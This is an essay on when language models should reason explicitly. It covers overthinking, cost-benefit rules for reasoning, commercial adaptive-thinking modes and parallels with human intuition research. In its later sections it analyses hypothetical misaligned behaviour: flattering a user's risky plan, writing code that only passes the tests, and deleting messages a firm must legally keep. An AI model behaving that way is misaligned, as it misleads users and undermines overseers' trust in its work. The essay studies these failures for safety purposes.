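# Adaptive allocation of explicit reasoning to hard cases in AI systems

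## Explicit reasoning in language models and self-talk in children

Explicit reasoning, also called chain of thought or thinking, is text that a language model writes to work towards an answer before giving it. It raises the success rate on many hard problems, but it takes time and money on every problem and often makes no difference on easy ones. Developers would therefore like models to reason about the problems that need it and answer the rest immediately. Psychologists have long studied something similar in children, who talk themselves through some tasks and do others in silence. Selective reasoning can also affect safety, because a model that reasons only when a problem looks hard may never check an answer that comes easily but is wrong, for example because the model tends to tell people what they want to hear.

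### How a model writes its way to an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers trained earlier models largely to predict the next word. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that this training did not explicitly teach them to reason.

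Explicit reasoning takes advantage of this loop. Each run of the network does a limited amount of computation, so a model that must begin its reply with the answer can do very little computation to find it. If it writes down an intermediate result first, that result becomes part of the input to every later run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. Without reasoning, a model answered "sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, why a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settled on the coffee bean. Both responses contain plenty of explanation, but in the failed one it came after the answer, so the model could only use it to justify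 what it had already written.

Many models can either reason explicitly before answering (reasoning mode) or answer at once (direct mode). The technical difference can be tiny. In the open models used in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a special marker opens a block for reasoning. The model fills this block in reasoning mode, while in direct mode the block closes empty before the answer. The trigger is whatever starts the reasoning for a given input. It may be outside the model, and according to *CounterRoute* (2026), developers of two-mode models typically leave the choice to the user. It may also be the model's own first token.

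Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the extra text. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, averaged over 16 runs on three sets of competition mathematics. The two AIME sets come from a contest for strong American school pupils and are much harder than the third.

| Problem set | Direct mode: correct | Direct mode: tokens | Reasoning mode: correct | Reasoning mode: tokens |
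|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.1% | 1,118 | 96.6% | 4,777 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.4% | 5,646 | 74.4% | 14,184 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 3,159 | 64.8% | 16,950 |

The gain from reasoning, for one model on one input, is the success rate in reasoning mode minus the success rate in direct mode. The average gain is 12.5 percentage points on MATH500 and 49 on AIME 2024. On MATH500, the model's direct answers were already right more than 80% of the time, so most of the additional tokens went to problems it could solve without them. Adaptive methods try to avoid generating these unnecessary tokens.

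Customers pay for a model's explicit reasoning. OpenAI tells developers that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a request, and it bills these tokens at the output rate even though the customer never sees them. If a request hits its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer can pay without getting a visible reply. In a sample bill in *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, thinking accounts for 312 of the 348 output tokens, or about 90%. Reasoning also makes the user wait longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time.

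Much of models' skill at this comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The developer has the model attempt a problem with a known solution several times. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward for a match. An update then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. In the simplest version, nobody grades the working itself, but ways of working that lead to right answers more often become more common. Researchers train most triggers the same way, and they favour mathematics for this. Kim and colleagues give two reasons: a program can verify the answer with certainty, and running both modes on the same problem shows whether reasoning helps that particular model. The method needs an answer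 key, which many of the requests people make to models don't have.

### Whether to reason, and how long to go on

Deciding whether to reason at all is different from deciding how long to continue, though the two are easy to confuse.

When asked for 7 + 5, a model in direct mode outputs "12". In reasoning mode, it might restate the question, count up from seven, confirm the total by counting up from five, and then write "12". The mistake was to start reasoning at all, since it didn't improve the answer.

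*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a theoretical paper on when further reasoning helps, gives the example of 47 × 83. A model that answers directly may get it wrong, while one that works step by step reliably reaches 3,901. (A large current model may well get this product right without working through it, but longer factors would make the same point.) In reasoning mode, the model might calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 3 = 141, then add them to get 3,901. The second decision is whether to stop there, check the result by subtracting 3 × 83 = 249 from 50 × 83 = 4,150, which again gives 3,901, or go on to a third and fourth method, each with its own chance of error.

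If the model had answered 3,801 immediately, that would have been a missed case, meaning an input on which reasoning would have improved the response but the trigger did not fire. Continuing for a page after reaching 3,901 is a failure to decide when to stop, and apparently a common one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models' reasoning continues substantially past the point at which the correct answer can first be recovered from it. Some of the extra reasoning does harm, because a later revision or contradiction overturns a correct answer. This happened more often when the model had to write the answer freely than when it picked from a list. *Free Energy Heuristics* describes another kind of harm, on questions that have no settled answer. A few steps of reasoning bring out the competing moral considerations and lead to a reasoned position, but fifteen steps sometimes lead to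 a less coherent one.

Some designs merge the decisions of whether to start reasoning and when to stop. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) have the model's first token select no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. Kim and colleagues train only the choice of whether to start, and say they leave open the question of when to stop. The two decisions can also draw on different information. *DyCon* (2026) notes that a model can estimate difficulty either before or during generation, and an estimate made during generation lets it switch to a quick answer once the problem turns out to be simple. The decision to stop can therefore use the reasoning so far. When the first token settles whether to start, that decision can use only the input and what the network computes from it, so an error that would emerge only during reasoning cannot trigger the reasoning.

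Difficulty here means how likely a given model is to fail on an input in direct mode. It differs from the gain from reasoning on the hardest problems. A problem far beyond a model's reach is as difficult as possible, but the gain is zero because reasoning fails as well. Kim and colleagues use the gap between the two modes as their stand-in for difficulty, and they drop from their training set problems that reasoning mode rarely solves. Novelty is the distance between an input and the model's training data. Multiplying two thirty-digit numbers is hard but not at all novel, while a game with newly invented rules may be novel and easy.

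### Private speech

Private speech is speech that a child addresses to no one else, often while working on something, such as "no, the blue one goes there". The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described it in 1923 as "egocentric speech" and considered it a sign of immaturity that would give way to proper communication as the child developed. His Soviet contemporary Lev Vygotsky thought children used it to regulate their own thinking and behaviour. In his account, a child first solves problems in conversation with a caregiver, then takes over the caregiver's part by talking aloud to herself, and finally does so silently, in inner speech. Vygotsky held that speech also becomes abbreviated as it turns inward, with the thinker leaving out what she already knows. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) review his account at length in *Inner Speech*. Later research has corrected him in places, since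 self-talk also serves for pretend play and language practice, and adults continue to use it. But it has largely supported the connection he drew between private speech and the difficulty of the task.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens a model's hidden chain of thought to the inner monologue that people report when they reflect on themselves. A closer parallel is Fernyhough's theoretical model of the mind, in which he suggests that adult inner speech is condensed by default and expands into something like a full dialogue under stress or cognitive challenge. Designers of adaptive models want a similar arrangement, with a default that uses little computation and a more intensive form reserved for hard cases.

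A child's self-talk grows out of conversation with other people, while a model's reasoning is shaped mostly by reward. A caregiver who asks "does that piece fit?" may also ask "would your sister like that?", and on Vygotsky's account the child can take over both questions. If a program scores a model by comparing its final answers with a key, it rewards only the habits that lead to matching answers.

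The contrast needs softening, because the reward builds on reasoning abilities that the model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with the base models they were built from. The researchers made hybrids in which the base model writes the text, and small changes to its internal activity induce particular steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The reasoning model's internal state determines which step to induce and when. For models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap in mathematics, with changes applied at only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly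 teaches a model when to use steps it already has. This is encouraging for efforts to train good timing, but the experiment tested the timing of steps within a stretch of reasoning, not the decision to begin one.

Conversation also influences how models reason. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), researchers rewarded a base model only for accuracy and correct formatting on arithmetic puzzles and misinformation detection, yet it began to question itself and shift between perspectives. Two small models that were first trained on dialogue-like reasoning then improved faster than versions trained on monologue, especially early on. The text that models learn from may thus preserve something of Vygotsky's route from dialogue to thought, although a model, unlike a child, has no conversation partner who cares about more than the right answer.

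### Misaligned cases

A misaligned case is an input on which the model's default response departs from what its developers and users intend, whether or not the model detects this. Suppose a man tells a model that he is about to leave his job and put all his savings into a café on a street where three cafés closed last year, and asks what it thinks. The model immediately flatters him, replying that the plan is inspiring and that fortune favours the brave. Its developers wanted it to give candid advice, and the man would want that too on reflection.

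The café exchange is unlike 47 × 83. People often ask for opinions on their plans, so the input is hardly novel, and the model produces the encouraging reply fluently. The case is difficult by the developers' standard because the model reliably fails it in direct mode, but the model may show nothing like uncertainty when it fails. A program also has no answer key for marking the reply wrong during training. If the model did start reasoning, it might only produce longer and better argued flattery. The café is a missed case only if reasoning would have led the model to mention the three closures.

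There are three competing views on when a model should reason explicitly. The most optimistic is that models can and should learn to reason only when it helps, through training on how much difference reasoning makes to their success. A sceptical view holds that this training will miss misaligned answers, because a response that comes easily from faulty values or habits shows no sign of difficulty that would trigger reasoning. The third view is that a rule, a separate monitor or a person should be able to force the model to reason when a mistake would have serious consequences, rather than leaving the decision to the model alone.

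## The view that models should learn to reason only when it pays

Researchers who want the model itself to choose between reasoning and direct mode usually begin with the problem of wasted computation. Reasoning models tend to write at length about questions they could have answered immediately, which is known as overthinking. On this view, a model should reason only when the expected improvement in the answer is worth the extra tokens.

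### Overthinking

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 open models, mostly on questions that a bright middle-school pupil could answer. Some of the models can run with or without explicit reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. These are the results for the largest, Qwen3-235B, with length in words.

| Questions | Direct mode: correct | Direct mode: words | Reasoning mode: correct | Reasoning mode: words |
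|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic | 97.4% | 47 | 100% | 320 |
| Harder school word problems (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 118 | 91.5% | 1,022 |
| Date arithmetic, easiest level | 95.9% | 71 | 99.4% | 261 |
| Date arithmetic, hardest level | 8.7% | 324 | 45.4% | 3,336 |

On first-grade arithmetic, reasoning made the model write nearly seven times as much text and fixed about one answer in 40. On questions that mainly require recalling a fact, reasoning brought almost no benefit at any level of difficulty. On simple mathematics, the gain was largest for models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters and mostly close to zero for bigger ones. A list of questions that benefit from reasoning would therefore go out of date with each new model, which is one argument for having each model learn when to reason.

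Much of the extra text comes after the model has reached its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models and found that 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens came after they had committed to a final answer. Besides overturning correct answers, this surplus can use up all the time allowed for a reply. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 working on a trivial task, joining the last letters of some words. It found the right answer within a few hundred tokens, then rederived and rechecked it for more than 5,000 tokens until the request timed out without a reply.

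Shortening all reasoning is a crude remedy because it can lower accuracy on hard problems. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss an "efficiency tax". One method compared in the paper, which removes reasoning that looks redundant, cut a small model's average on AIME 2024 from about 14,200 tokens to 8,000. The share of problems that the model solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 46% to 36%. On much easier school problems, the same method saved only 44 tokens out of 590. It therefore cut the most where the tokens had been helping the model, though a similar cut on AIME 2025 did not lower accuracy.

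### The decision rule

The alternative is to decide case by case. A model should reason about a question when

value of a correct answer × gain from reasoning > cost of the extra tokens.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, reasoning subtracts 0.10 from the score, and three questions have different success rates.

| Question | Success in direct mode | Success in reasoning mode | Gain | Gain minus cost | Reason? |
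|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.08 | No |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | +0.35 | Yes |
| Hopeless | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | No |

Only the middling question earns its reasoning, even though the hopeless one is harder.

The choice of trigger affects the totals. Given one question of each kind, the expected total after deducting for tokens is 1.37 for a model that never reasons and 1.57 for one that always reasons. A model that follows the rule gets 1.72. One that reasons whenever its direct answer would probably be wrong gets 1.65, because it wastes tokens on the hopeless question.

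The rule also makes it easier to justify skipping reasoning than starting it. Reasoning can raise accuracy to 100% at most, so with a penalty of 0.10 it can't be worthwhile on any question that the model already gets right more than 90% of the time. A trigger could safely skip those questions based on well-founded confidence alone. Low confidence is a much less useful guide, because it is equally consistent with a moderately hard question that reasoning could help with and one that the model can't solve either way. To distinguish them, the trigger needs a prediction of how the reasoning would go before it starts, which training in both modes is meant to provide.

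In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) apply a version of the rule to real models. They divide the accuracy gain, in percentage points, by the factor by which reasoning multiplies the tokens. They set break-even at 1, so a gain of five points for five times the tokens breaks even. For a model that writes ten times as much when it reasons, this convention gives the cost of 0.10 used in the example. If words are counted instead of tokens, the first-grade arithmetic in Zhang and colleagues' results scores about 0.4, which is below break-even, while GSM8K scores 1.9.

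The hardest date questions score about 3.6, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion from the same results that thinking is valuable only in a "narrow middle ground". They point out that accuracy with reasoning levels off at around half on the harder date questions, and they attribute this to a limit on what the model can represent. But the rule depends on the gain from reasoning, and that gain was still growing at the hardest level because direct answers got worse faster than reasoned ones. Some questions are surely too hard for reasoning to help, but even the hardest of these date questions were not.

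Across 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, Wani and colleagues found that the kind of task predicted how much reasoning helped better than the task's nominal difficulty did. Reasoning helped most on competition mathematics, where each step constrains the next, and little on tests of expert knowledge, because it can't reliably supply a missing fact. This is good evidence against using human ratings of difficulty to decide when a model should reason. It is weaker evidence against using the model's likelihood of failure, because reasoning helped little on the knowledge tests partly because strong models already do well on them without explicit reasoning. The results are also averages over whole benchmarks, so they can't show which individual questions benefited enough to justify the extra tokens.

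The same comparison covers models that offer several levels of reasoning. Going from medium to the highest level raised GPT-5.2's score on AIME 2025 by 2.3 points and lowered its score on a programming benchmark by 0.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on a 198-question science test when it went from high to maximum, but that is only three or four questions and could be chance. The diminishing returns are clearer than the losses. In every model family with several levels, each extra token added less accuracy as the level rose.

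### The value of computation

The rule is much older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Good was thinking of chess programs, which can't examine every line of play and must choose among them. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later treated the choice as a sequence of decisions, with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal, and used this approach to control an Othello program.

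De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give Russell and Wefald's value of computation in this form:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E[U(a′) | b′] − max_a E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's belief before computation c, b′ is its belief afterwards, and U is the utility of an action. The formula measures how much the computation raises the expected utility of the best action, averaged over its possible results, minus the utility lost by computing. A computation that could never change the agent's choice is worth nothing, even if it makes the agent more confident. The agent should stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

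A trigger for explicit reasoning has to value the whole stretch of reasoning, not just the next step. Hay and colleagues note that a system that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes several computations. When multiplying 47 by 83, for example, working out that 47 × 3 = 141 is useless on its own, and the benefit comes only with the final addition.

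De Sabbata and colleagues turned the formula into a reward for training language models. The reward is how much a chain of thought raises the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. Two small Llama models trained this way generated 23 to 32% fewer tokens than versions trained on correctness alone, with about the same or slightly higher accuracy.

Using the logarithm of the probability, however, can reward reasoning most where it almost never succeeds, even when the developer accepts the decision rule. If the success rates of the three questions above stand in for the model's probabilities, the reward for reasoning before the length penalty is 0.02 on the easy question, 0.75 on the middling one and 0.92 on the hopeless one. The hopeless question gets the largest reward because going from 0.02 to 0.05 multiplies the probability by two and a half.

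Psychologists explain mental effort in a similar way with the theory of the expected value of control. It holds that people consider the reward for doing well and their efficacy, meaning how far the reward depends on their performance. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, found that participants exerted more control when either was higher. Reward corresponds to the value of a correct answer, and efficacy is at least close to the gain from reasoning. If the theory is right, people hold back on tasks where effort would achieve little. Children's self-talk, which seems to peak at middling difficulty, would also fit this pattern.

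### Adaptive thinking in commercial models

The large laboratories now sell models that make this choice. Anthropic's version is "adaptive thinking", and the fullest account of how it works in current models is in AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, documentation from the Amazon business that offers Claude to its cloud customers. The model assesses how complex a request is and decides whether to think and for how long. The customer doesn't set a number of tokens but chooses one of five effort levels:

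| Effort | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| low | Skips thinking on simple tasks |
| medium | May skip thinking on very simple queries |
| high | Always thinks |
| xhigh | Always thinks, at greater depth |
| max | Always thinks, with no limit on depth |

The default effort is generally high, although Claude Haiku 5.5 defaults to medium. The same documentation says that models "almost always" think at high effort, so their thinking rate at that setting is close to 100%, and they mostly adapt how long they think. A customer who wants a model that often answers directly has to lower the effort or turn thinking off, though Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 don't allow thinking to be turned off.

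Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a model will still think about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at a higher level. Effort thus works rather like the price of tokens in the decision rule, except that the customer chooses the setting and the model decides how much to reason in response. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises keeping max effort for frontier problems, because on most work it adds a lot of cost for small improvements, and on some tasks it can lead to overthinking.

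AWS suggests that customers who find a model thinks too often tell it that thinking "should only be used when it will meaningfully improve answer quality", which is close to the decision rule in plain English. AWS also warns that such steering may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning, and advises customers to measure the effect on their own work first.

OpenAI uses triggers both inside and outside the model. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) introduced GPT-5.1 Instant, which determines when to reason before responding, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which adjusts how long it reasons. A separate router, GPT-5.1 Auto, sends each query to one of them. Willison, in a blog post of the same name as the addendum, found this if anything more confusing than GPT-5's router. However, if the router sends a difficult question to Instant by mistake, Instant may still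 reason before responding.

According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's data show GPT-5.1 spending 57% less time than GPT-5 on the easiest tasks and 71% more on the hardest. If the figures are accurate, the model moved its effort towards harder tasks. The figures don't show whether the extra time improved its results, since some of those tasks may be too hard for it to solve however long it reasons.

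Neither company has explained how its models learned when to reason. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news report on a model with adaptive thinking, lists the training details as undisclosed. OpenAI's addendum reports safety scores for GPT-5.1 but doesn't explain how Instant learned when to reason. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these models reason when it would improve the answer or just when a request looks difficult. The word "complexity" in the AWS documentation suggests the latter, but a line of product documentation is weak evidence about training.

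### Rare and costly errors

The first objection to the decision rule is that a model trained to maximise its average reward may not learn to avoid errors that are rare but very harmful. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is about a medicine that is dangerous in combination with another the user has mentioned, and that reasoning raises the success rate on such requests from 0.5 to 1. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and reasoning carries a penalty of 0.10, learning to reason about these requests adds 0.4 once in 10,000 times, or 0.00004 to the average reward, which is too little to have much effect on training. But if a wrong answer there does 5,000 units of damage, failing to reason does 0.25 units of damage per request, averaged over all requests. That is more than the 0.10 penalty for reasoning about every request, so a trigger with an excellent average score could be worse than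 always reasoning.

Defenders reply that the value in the rule need not be 1. The model of human effort in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* assigns separate values to correct and wrong outcomes. Under this version, reasoning is worthwhile when the difference between the two values, multiplied by the gain, exceeds the cost. If a correct answer to the easy question is worth 1 and a wrong one −9, the difference is 10, so the gain of 0.02 is worth 0.20 and the model should reason after all. People also seem to consider the consequences of failure when deciding how hard to try, although *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* notes that researchers know much less about how people respond to possible punishment than about how they respond to reward.

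The rule has been used before where mistakes are serious. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes applying the expected value of computation in a high-stakes medical domain. Wani and colleagues say that users can adjust the break-even point according to how much they value accuracy. For multi-step systems, they recommend reserving maximum effort for final decisions, high-stakes checks and steps whose failure would ruin everything else, and using it only after measuring that it helps.

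The corrected rule answers the objection in principle, but applying it is harder because someone has to know which cases should have high values. An engineer who designs a sequence of steps can mark the one that sends the payment. In open conversation, the trigger has to detect the stakes from the request, and the question about the medicine may look like thousands of harmless ones. If the trigger can't distinguish them, the system has to reason about all of them to follow the corrected rule, which eliminates the savings.

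Rare cases are also scarce in training data. Shim and colleagues trained on about 40,000 problems, and a random sample of that size would contain around four requests of a type that occurs once in 10,000. Developers can deliberately collect more, but only if they already know what kind of mistake to look for.

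## The view that misaligned answers will not trigger reasoning

A rare but serious error lowers a model's reward whenever it occurs in training, so training discourages it at least a little. Sceptics of learned triggers for reasoning worry more about answers that training rewards but the developers would not want. If a model gets the same reward for flattering a man about his café plan as for advising him, nothing in its training shows that his question needs thought.

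### How a misaligned answer comes to look easy

What follows is an argument assembled from parts, not a report of one author's position on AI systems. Research on adaptive models, such as the work of Kim and colleagues, provides the trigger trained on reward. The psychology of reasoning provides the idea that a wrong answer can come to mind without any sense of difficulty. Together they give these steps:

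1. The network that would write the answer also computes whether to reason about it first.
2. Training makes the trigger more likely to fire on inputs where reasoning raises the reward by more than the extra tokens cost.
3. On some inputs, the reward scores a misaligned answer as correct.
4. If the answer that follows reasoning scores no better, the measured gain from reasoning is zero.
5. Reasoning still costs tokens, so training favours direct mode on those inputs.
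6. By the only measure that the trigger learns from, these inputs look like easy ones. The model therefore answers them at once, even where reasoning would have exposed the fault.

Here is how this could work for the café, using invented numbers. Suppose the model always flatters in direct mode but gives candid advice 60% of the time when it reasons, and reasoning again subtracts 0.10 from the score.

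| How the reply is scored | Direct mode | Reasoning mode | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By whether the advice is candid | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| By a grader that passes 90% of all replies | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
| By a grader that passes 90% of flattering replies and 70% of candid ones | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.12 | −0.22 |

By the developers' own standard, the café question is among those that most need reasoning. The undiscriminating grader makes it look like a question the model already answers well. The grader that prefers flattery produces a worse result than the tie in step 4, because reasoning leads to candour, which lowers the reward. Training would therefore discourage reasoning even if there were no penalty for using tokens. Developers could easily end up with such a grader if they trained on ratings from users who enjoy encouragement.

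How often step 3 applies depends on the training. Kim and colleagues trained their trigger on mathematics with an exact answer key, which almost never accepts a wrong answer. But the trigger has had no feedback on questions like the café one. Whether it fires on them depends on what they resemble, and a short everyday request with a fluent reply probably resembles an easy problem more than a hard one. This is a guess about how training carries over to new inputs, and it could be wrong. The numbered argument is stronger for models whose developers train the trigger on open conversation, where people or other models give the scores.

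Step 1 matters less to the argument than it seems to, because a separate router trained on the same reward would learn to skip reasoning in the same cases. Moving the decision outside the model would not help unless the outside trigger had different information. Using one network both to answer and to decide when to reason adds another risk, because whatever produced the wrong answer may also distort the estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

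### Four ways to miss a case

A model may be confident and wrong. For example, a model asked how many days after 28 February 2028 the first of March falls might answer "one", because that is the usual answer, but 2028 is a leap year, so the answer is two. A single line of reasoning would probably fix this, since the model knows the rule for leap years. Kim and colleagues' results include errors of this general type. They had a small model answer directly whenever its probability of choosing direct mode was at least 0.75. It skipped reasoning on 62 of the 500 MATH500 problems and got four of those wrong. With the threshold at 0.70, it skipped reasoning on 155 and got 16 wrong. Reasoning would not have corrected all of these errors. Compared with reasoning on every problem, the total number of correct answers rose by one at the 0.75 threshold and fell by seven at 0.70.

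In other cases the model is wrong because training rewarded the error. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a function, and the model writes code that only returns the values the tests check for. The tests pass, but the function is useless for any other input. If the developers' grader ran only the tests, this trick earned full marks throughout training. Reasoning might lead the model to consider what the programmer wants the function for, but it might equally help the model find the trick, because the same reward shaped how it reasons. Reasoning corrects the error only if training corrupted the model's reasoning less than its first response.

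A situation can also look routine even though something relevant has changed. For example, a model that pays a firm's bills might receive the usual monthly invoice from the usual supplier, for about the usual amount, but with a new bank account number. Changing the account number is a common method of fraud. The invoice closely resembles thousands that the model has handled correctly, so neither a measure of novelty nor a measure of difficulty would flag it. Reasoning has a good chance of helping here if it compares the new invoice with the old ones, but it would miss the new account number if it only checked the arithmetic.

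The hardest failure to repair is one in which the model registers the conflict but doesn't treat it as a problem. Suppose an employee tells a model to free up storage by deleting old messages. The model's internal state reflects that one folder concerns a lawsuit and that firms must keep such messages, but the model gives this little weight beside a clear instruction. If it reasoned, it would probably mention the lawsuit and delete the messages anyway, because it already has the relevant facts and weighs them badly. But if it skips reasoning, people can't read that mention of the lawsuit and step in.

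A case counts as missed only if reasoning could have improved the response. The leap year and invoice examples clearly meet this condition. The useless function may or may not, and the deleted messages probably don't. The argument about triggers therefore matters only for models that would answer better with reasoning than without it. If training has given a model the same bad standard in both modes, it would still give the bad answer with a perfect trigger, and would take longer to do so.

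### The bat and the ball

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people, most famously with this question: "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total. The bat costs $1 ..." Ten cents comes to mind at once, and most participants give that answer. But if the ball cost $0.10, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is $0.05, which makes the bat $1.05.

Nearly any adult could do the addition that shows ten cents is wrong. People make the mistake because nothing prompts them to check. Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe a general pattern in which a fast default answer stands unless slower, more effortful reasoning intervenes. This pattern alone does not explain what triggers the slower reasoning.

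Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, proposed that a first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, which *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) defines as the degree to which that answer feels right. People keep the answer when the feeling is strong, but take longer to reconsider and are more likely to change their minds when it is weak. The feeling is a trigger in much the sense used for language models, and how well it works depends on what produces it.

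Thompson tested the idea on 104 people with a version of Wason's selection task. Suppose four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only an A paired with something other than a 3 breaks the rule, so checking it requires turning over the A and the 7. People are often drawn to the A and the 3 because the rule mentions them. Thompson's participants decided about one card at a time. They gave a fast, intuitive response, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider it. Choosing a card named in the rule was faster and felt more right than other answers, and participants spent less time rethinking those choices and changed them less often. Matching the words of the rule gives the correct decision about the A but the wrong one about the 3, so people can't use a feeling that comes from matching to tell which decision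 is correct.

Other experiments suggest that ease produces the feeling. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in a book chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning*, describe an earlier study that used the same procedure with arguments such as this one: some artists are beekeepers and all chemists are artists, so some beekeepers are chemists. The conclusion sounds natural because it repeats the "some" of the weaker premise, but it doesn't follow, because there may be no chemists among the artists who keep bees. Participants judged natural-sounding conclusions like this one faster, felt surer of their judgements and reconsidered them less. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found that varying how long it took people to enter a response made no difference to the feeling, which probably depends on how quickly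 the answer comes to mind.

The ease of reaching an answer is a useful guide to its correctness when easy answers are usually right, but a bad one on problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and apparently on many others. According to Ackerman and Thompson, the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy is only modest on simple tasks and can be as low as zero on difficult ones. Familiar material also raises confidence without making a problem easier. Both findings support the sceptics, since a flattering reply to a familiar kind of question would rate highly for both ease and familiarity.

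The parallel isn't exact. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no real equivalent of a quick answer, and the closest thing is an answer to which it gives a high probability. Also, nobody has trained people to answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, and they accept that they were wrong when they see the addition. A model rewarded for flattery in training might defend the flattery.

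In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich distinguishes these failures by what a person needs to solve such problems. The person must detect that the first answer needs overriding, override it, and have the knowledge and rules to supply a better one, which he calls mindware. Most people who say ten cents have the mindware but don't detect the need to use it. The leap-year error is similar. A person who lacks the mindware may have nothing to check the first answer against, so a gap in knowledge also becomes a failure of detection. A model whose training taught it that encouragement is good advice is in something like that position. It would need a better idea of what good advice is before any conflict could arise.

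Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) add that people who rely on intuition alone will not detect a conflict between intuition and deliberation. In the bat-and-ball problem, people who work out that the ball costs five cents can also see why ten is tempting, but those who stop at ten have seen only one answer. A trigger that has to operate before reasoning starts will miss the conflict for the same reason.

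### Conflict between trained habits

People are not completely unaware of such errors, however. The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that people draw on both intuitive beliefs and logical principles from the start. If these suggest different answers, the conflict can make people switch to deliberation. Someone who says ten cents may have a faint sense that the sum is off. Ackerman and Thompson report experiments on the bat-and-ball problem and similar ones in which participants had a stronger feeling of error after wrong answers than after right ones. The participants could not correct their answers, so the experiments don't show whether that feeling would have made them think again.

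One test of the routine-looking case is to ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answer "two" and fail to notice that it was Noah who took them. On the usual account, people who make this mistake don't sense it at all. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) revised that account after three experiments in which participants answered first under time pressure while doing a second task, and then again with unlimited time. If people can be sensitive to a wrong name that they never consciously notice, a model's internal state might likewise reflect the new bank account number on the invoice even when its default response is to pay.

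This matters because the sceptical argument is sound only if the trigger depends solely on difficulty as the reward measures it. A real model has learned habits from many kinds of training, some of which may have taught it to encourage people and others to warn them about financial risk. In the café case, it might be uncertain how to begin, with a probability of 0.55 on praising the plan and 0.40 on asking about the three closures, regardless of how the grader would have scored either reply.

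Whether the uncertainty would start any reasoning depends on how the trigger works. A trigger has no measured gain for a new input, so it has to rely on features that went with a high gain in training. If closely matched first answers predicted in mathematics that reasoning would help, the trigger may also fire on closely matched answers in a conversation about cafés, even though the grader would have found no gain there.

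Sceptics can reasonably reply that training can remove the warning sign as well as the response to it. If developers keep rewarding flattery, the probability of the encouraging opening may climb from 0.55 to 0.99, leaving no visible conflict. Training may also stop the trigger from applying what it learned from mathematics to conversations of this type. Internal conflict therefore offers the most protection where different parts of the training rewarded conflicting behaviour, and the least against habits that nearly all of the training rewarded, which are the habits the argument is about.

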